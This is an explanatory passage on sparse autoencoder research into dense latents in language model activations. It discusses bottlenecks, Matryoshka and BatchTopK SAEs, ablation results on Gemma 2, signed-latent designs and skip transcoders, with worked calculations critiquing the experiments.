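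Deng and colleagues found that the absorbed component consists of the top principal components and outlier dimensions, which are individual entries of the activation with unusually large values. The order of learning may explain this. Early in training, a linear path reduces reconstruction error most by copying the directions of greatest variance. Once it has copied them, learning them in the latents as well would not reduce the error further.

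### BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

Deng and colleagues added the bottleneck to two kinds of SAE. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the Bk largest pre-activations across a batch of B tokens, whereas a TopK SAE keeps k latents on each token. The average is still k active latents per token, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so a token's latents no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

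When a dense latent fires under TopK, it displaces the weakest active latent on the same token, which may be very weak. Under BatchTopK, it displaces the weakest one in the batch. In a large batch, that weakest activation hardly varies, so if we call it θ, a firing with value a gains a² − θ². This is the same as an L0 penalty with λ = θ². BatchTopK therefore no longer rewards filling places on tokens with little to represent, but a direction with high variance is still worth copying with a dense latent.

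A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another. The first m₁ latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. With G sizes, the reconstruction loss is

Σ_g ‖x − b_dec − Σ_{i ≤ m_g} f_i(x) d_i‖²

where g runs from 1 to G. The purpose is to prevent feature absorption, which *SAEBench* (2025) explains with categories that contain one another. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with latents for both would fire two latents on each mention of a pig. It can save a firing by learning one latent for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. The broad latent then has arbitrary-looking gaps. A latent for words starting with S might fire on 95 percent of them and fail on the rest. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary may have no room for a pig latent, so leaving pigs out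 of the mammal latent would increase its error.

The nested loss probably encourages dense latents too. A latent in the smallest dictionary can reduce all G error terms, while one that appears only in the largest dictionary can reduce just one. The smaller dictionaries therefore suit latents that improve reconstruction on many tokens, and a dense pair does this better than almost any other latents.

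### Fewer dense latents at the same sparsity

With the rank-24 bottleneck, the number of dense latents fell by up to 84 percent, which is good evidence that a few linear directions produce most of them at this layer. But we would expect a large drop whether or not those directions are meaningful, because a bottleneck would absorb the added noise in the earlier thought experiment just as well.

Deng and colleagues also report that both types of SAE did better at matched sparsity on two tests of their latents. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from the values of a few latents. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most relevant to one concept and checks whether a classifier for that concept gets worse while classifiers for other concepts do not. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) gave the second test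 low priority because an audit that year had questioned its reliability.

L0 counts only latents, so matching sparsity by L0 leaves out the 24 numbers that the bottleneck passes along on every token. If 24 antipodal pairs had been copying directions with a variance of 10λ, they would have used 18 active latents per token. At the same L0, the SAE with the bottleneck can activate other latents instead, which may partly explain its better probing scores. An ordinary SAE with an L0 about 18 higher would be a useful comparison, particularly if the probes could use only its non-dense latents.

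The bottleneck has a clear advantage over DeepMind's frequency penalty, which can reduce the number of dense latents by splitting one into several that are hard to interpret. With a bottleneck, the SAE doesn't have to split the dense content this way, and researchers know where to find it.

### Removing the absorbed component

Deng and colleagues then removed the absorbed component from the running model and measured the cross-entropy of its next-token predictions. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. The last column below gives their results in bits, assuming that the intact model scores 3.5 bits per token, which is plausible for web text but is not their figure.

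| What is removed | Cross-entropy multiplied by | Bits, if the intact model scores 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The component absorbed by the bottleneck | 7.5 | 26 |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| The 787 sparse latents most aligned with the component | 2.9 | 10 |

The comparison with principal components is a control that Sun and colleagues' removal experiment lacked. The top 24 principal components contain at least as much variance as any other 24-dimensional subspace. The absorbed component is geometrically almost identical to them, yet removing it does far more damage, so the extra damage can't come from removing more variance. Deng and colleagues conclude that the component is causally necessary and call it a "computational scaffold".

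The size of the effect suggests that removing the component does more than remove information. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and a model that gave them all equal probability would score log₂ 256,000, or about 18 bits. Unless the intact model scored below 2.4 bits, removing the component made its predictions worse than uniform guessing. A model that had only lost some information could still beat uniform guessing by predicting common words. To score 26 bits, it has to be confidently wrong, as we might expect when later layers receive inputs unlike any they saw in training.

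This kind of disruption could explain part of the gap between 7.5 and 2.8, depending on how each component was subtracted. Variance is measured around the average, so principal components may miss a large constant present on every token. Subtracting UVx can remove that constant, while subtracting only the variation along the principal components does not. Later layers may depend on the constant even though it carries no information.

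Subtracting UVx can also add a false signal. Training only requires that the bottleneck and the latents together reproduce x, so UVx need not be an exact projection of x onto any subspace. Suppose an activation has a value of 50 along one outlier direction and values of about 1 along ordinary ones. Subtracting its component along a direction tilted by 5 degrees leaves a remainder of 50 × sin 5°, or about 4.4. Nearly all of this remainder lies along an ordinary direction, where it is more than four times the normal value. Subtracting the components in two nearly identical subspaces can therefore do very different amounts of damage.

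Research on SAE errors has had a similar problem with baselines. Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions hurt a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did. The difference disappeared in later studies that used more realistic random changes. These moved an activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations.

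A similar test would help here, in which a researcher replaces the component with one from a random token in another text instead of deleting it. The component would keep its usual size, average and distribution but no longer match its context. If predictions got nearly as bad as they did after deletion, the model must be using the component's particular values. If they got only slightly worse, most of the damage from deletion would have come from the component's absence.

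Removing the component also lowered the accuracy of topic classification on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, from 98.7 percent to chance. Removing 2,048 topic-aligned sparse latents barely changed it. The drop is surprising because the remaining 2,280 dimensions should still distinguish a question about molecules from one about contracts. A classifier trained on intact activations could fail simply because its inputs had shifted. If a classifier trained on the altered activations also did no better than chance, the component would contain nearly all the topic information.

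If it does, the result is also relevant to the context-binding latents, which Sun and colleagues think stand for different topics in different documents. Such latents would be of little use for sorting questions from many documents into fixed subjects, so at least part of the component would have to represent topics consistently across documents.

The comparison with 787 latents is less even than it looks. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 60, a typical set of 787 would include only about three active latents per token. The other active latents, along with the reconstruction error, could preserve much of the component. Deng and colleagues also interpret the result this way, saying that sparse dictionaries encode the component redundantly. Delisle and Tan's experiments give similar evidence, since their SAEs built a single principal component out of dozens of partly aligned latents.

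### What the bottleneck leaves to explain

The bottleneck is linear, so each of its 24 numbers is a fixed weighted sum of the activation's entries. It therefore can't hide the kind of nonlinear computation that a group of dense latents can carry out.

The 24 numbers still need an explanation, and they may be harder to interpret than dense latents. For any invertible 24 × 24 matrix R,

U V = (U R)(R⁻¹ V)

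so we can mix the numbers in any way we like and undo the mixing in U, without changing the output. An SAE's loss has at least a weak preference for some axes, but the bottleneck has none. If it absorbed a position signal, the signal could be spread across all 24 numbers, and someone would have to find it again by other means, such as by fitting a probe for position.

Even in the best case, 16 percent of the dense latents remained. Some may lie along dense directions that did not fit into rank 24. Others may respond to features that are off on most tokens. If a feature is present on 15 percent of tokens, its latent is dense, but using a bottleneck dimension for it would save only 0.15λ per token, much less than that dimension could save elsewhere.

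The remaining dense latents may produce nonlinear output. In the earlier V-shaped example, one direction held a and a perpendicular one held |a|. A rank-1 bottleneck could copy the first, but the SAE would still need latents for the second, and they would fire often. Measuring the nonlinear share of the remaining latents' output would show whether the bottleneck had removed the simple copies and left the more complicated dense latents.

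### Signed latents

A more modest change is to let latents take negative values. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the standard activation functions from the same problem, finding the values closest to the pre-activations under some sparsity rule. An L1 penalty leads to ReLU, an L0 penalty to JumpReLU, and a cap of k active latents to TopK. All three derivations also require the values to be non-negative. The AbsTopK SAE drops that requirement and keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. In one of the paper's examples, a single latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman".

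A single signed latent can therefore do the work of an antipodal pair. For a Gaussian direction with a variance of 10λ, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Representation | Dictionary entries | Firing frequency of each latent | Contribution to L0 | Latents above 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 38% | 0.75 | 2 |
| Signed latent | 1 | 75% | 0.75 | 1 |
| Bottleneck dimension | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

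Merging the pair frees a dictionary entry but leaves L0 unchanged, because only one latent of the pair fired at a time. Merging every pair halves the number of dense latents and doubles their density. In the earlier dictionary, the 80 dense latents that each fire on 20 percent of tokens would become 40 that each fire on 40 percent, and they would still account for 16 of the 60 latents active on an average token.

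Merging two latents that each fire on 6 percent of tokens can create a dense latent that fires on 12 percent. For a Gaussian direction, each latent of a pair passes the 10 percent threshold at a variance of 0.61λ, but a signed latent passes it at 0.37λ. A signed SAE could therefore have more latents above the threshold than an ordinary one if many directions have variances between those values. Research on signed latents mainly compares accuracy, steering and dead latents rather than firing frequency.

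Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and found that AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. They also steered two of the models towards safer behaviour. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, this raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and 78.2 with TopK. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and 75.2 with TopK. A simple supervised method, which takes the difference between the average activations of two labelled sets, did slightly better than AbsTopK on HarmBench in the other three settings.

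A signed SAE has an advantage at equal dictionary size because each latent can point in two directions, so part of the improvement may be what any SAE gains from a larger dictionary. Zhu and colleagues also set the JumpReLU thresholds by hand instead of training them, which may have made that baseline weaker than usual.

Wieciech and colleagues dealt with the first problem by giving the signed SAE half as many latents. Each latent in their sign-aware Gated SAE fires positively when its gate value is above one threshold, negatively when it is below another, and not at all in between. Both signs use the same decoder vector. They trained it with 16,384 latents on the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual streams of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, and compared it with Gated SAEs of 32,768 latents. At an L0 of 64, the signed SAEs explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 percentage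 points more of the variance than the Gated SAEs.

Most of this success probably has little to do with merging pairs. On SmolLM3-3B's MLP outputs, the signed SAE's fraction of dead latents was 82 percentage points lower than the larger Gated SAE's, so the Gated SAE had at most about 5,900 live latents. A comparison at equal size better shows what signs contribute. There the signed SAE explained 1.3 to 1.7 points more variance on MLP outputs, but the differences in the residual streams were only +0.01 and −0.2 points. Most research on dense latents has studied the residual stream, where signs seem to make almost no difference to accuracy.

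Dense pairs are too few to change this. Wieciech and colleagues calculate that if a fraction p of the features come in opposite pairs, a signed SAE needs only 1 − p/2 times as many latents. Each signed latent has three extra parameters, so with 2,048-dimensional activations the design saves parameters once p exceeds about 0.29 percent. The 80 dense latents in the earlier example make up 0.06 percent of their dictionary, so if they were the only latents with opposites, signed latents would increase the number of parameters.

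Signed latents may not be easier to interpret either. In a blinded audit, judges could rarely name an opposition between the two sides of a signed latent, or between the two latents in a nearly antipodal pair from an ordinary Gated SAE. A signed latent might use its positive side for one feature and its negative side for an unrelated one, provided the two rarely occur together. However, changing one signed latent moved the language model's behaviour in opposite directions, while changing a pair of "opposite" non-negative latents did not. Signed latents may therefore be better for interventions, even when nobody can say what their two sides mean.

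### Skip connections and other recent designs

The largest recent release, Gemma Scope 2, relies on a frequency penalty to prevent dense latents in its SAEs, but it gives many of its transcoders a separate linear path. McDougall and colleagues call these skip transcoders. They predict an MLP's output as

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

Unlike the bottleneck, W_skip can have full rank, because even the best linear map of the input can't reproduce the MLP's nonlinear output, so the latents are still needed to reconstruct the rest. The map makes antipodal pairs redundant when they only reproduce a linear part of the MLP, but latents that compute something like |a| would still be useful.

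Transcoders with skip connections explained more of the variance at a given L0 and produced more compact attribution graphs, which map the latents that influence a particular prediction. McDougall and colleagues released most of the transcoders both with and without the skip connection, so a researcher could compare how often latents fire in the two versions to see how much of the frequent firing had served to approximate a linear function. Because the penalty suppresses very dense latents in both versions, the comparison would need a density threshold below 10 percent.

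*ReSAE* (2026) fits an affine map from the activations at one layer to those at a later one, subtracts the prediction, and trains an SAE on the remainder. The aim is for each SAE to encode only information that is new at its layer. Sun and colleagues found that layers 10 to 22 of Gemma 2 2B share much of their dense subspace, so this subtraction should remove a large part of it from the later SAEs. The first SAE in the chain has no earlier layer to predict from and receives the full activation minus its average, so its dense latents would remain.

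The frequency penalty has also spread beyond SAEs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components, and penalises components that are needed on many inputs. Its penalty rises slightly faster than in proportion to frequency because, in a toy model with 64 small circuits in eight groups, a proportional penalty gives no incentive to separate the circuits within a group.

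Suppose 64 circuits are each needed on 1 percent of inputs, and no two circuits in a group of eight are needed together. Eight components that each combine a group would each be active on 8 percent of inputs, while 64 separate components would each be active on 1 percent, so the frequencies add up to 0.64 either way. If the penalty were proportional to frequency to the power of 1.1, separating the circuits would lower it by about 19 percent. The researchers are not confident that this is the best way to keep components simple. A component that does one simple thing on 8 percent of inputs would receive the same penalty as one that mixes eight circuits.
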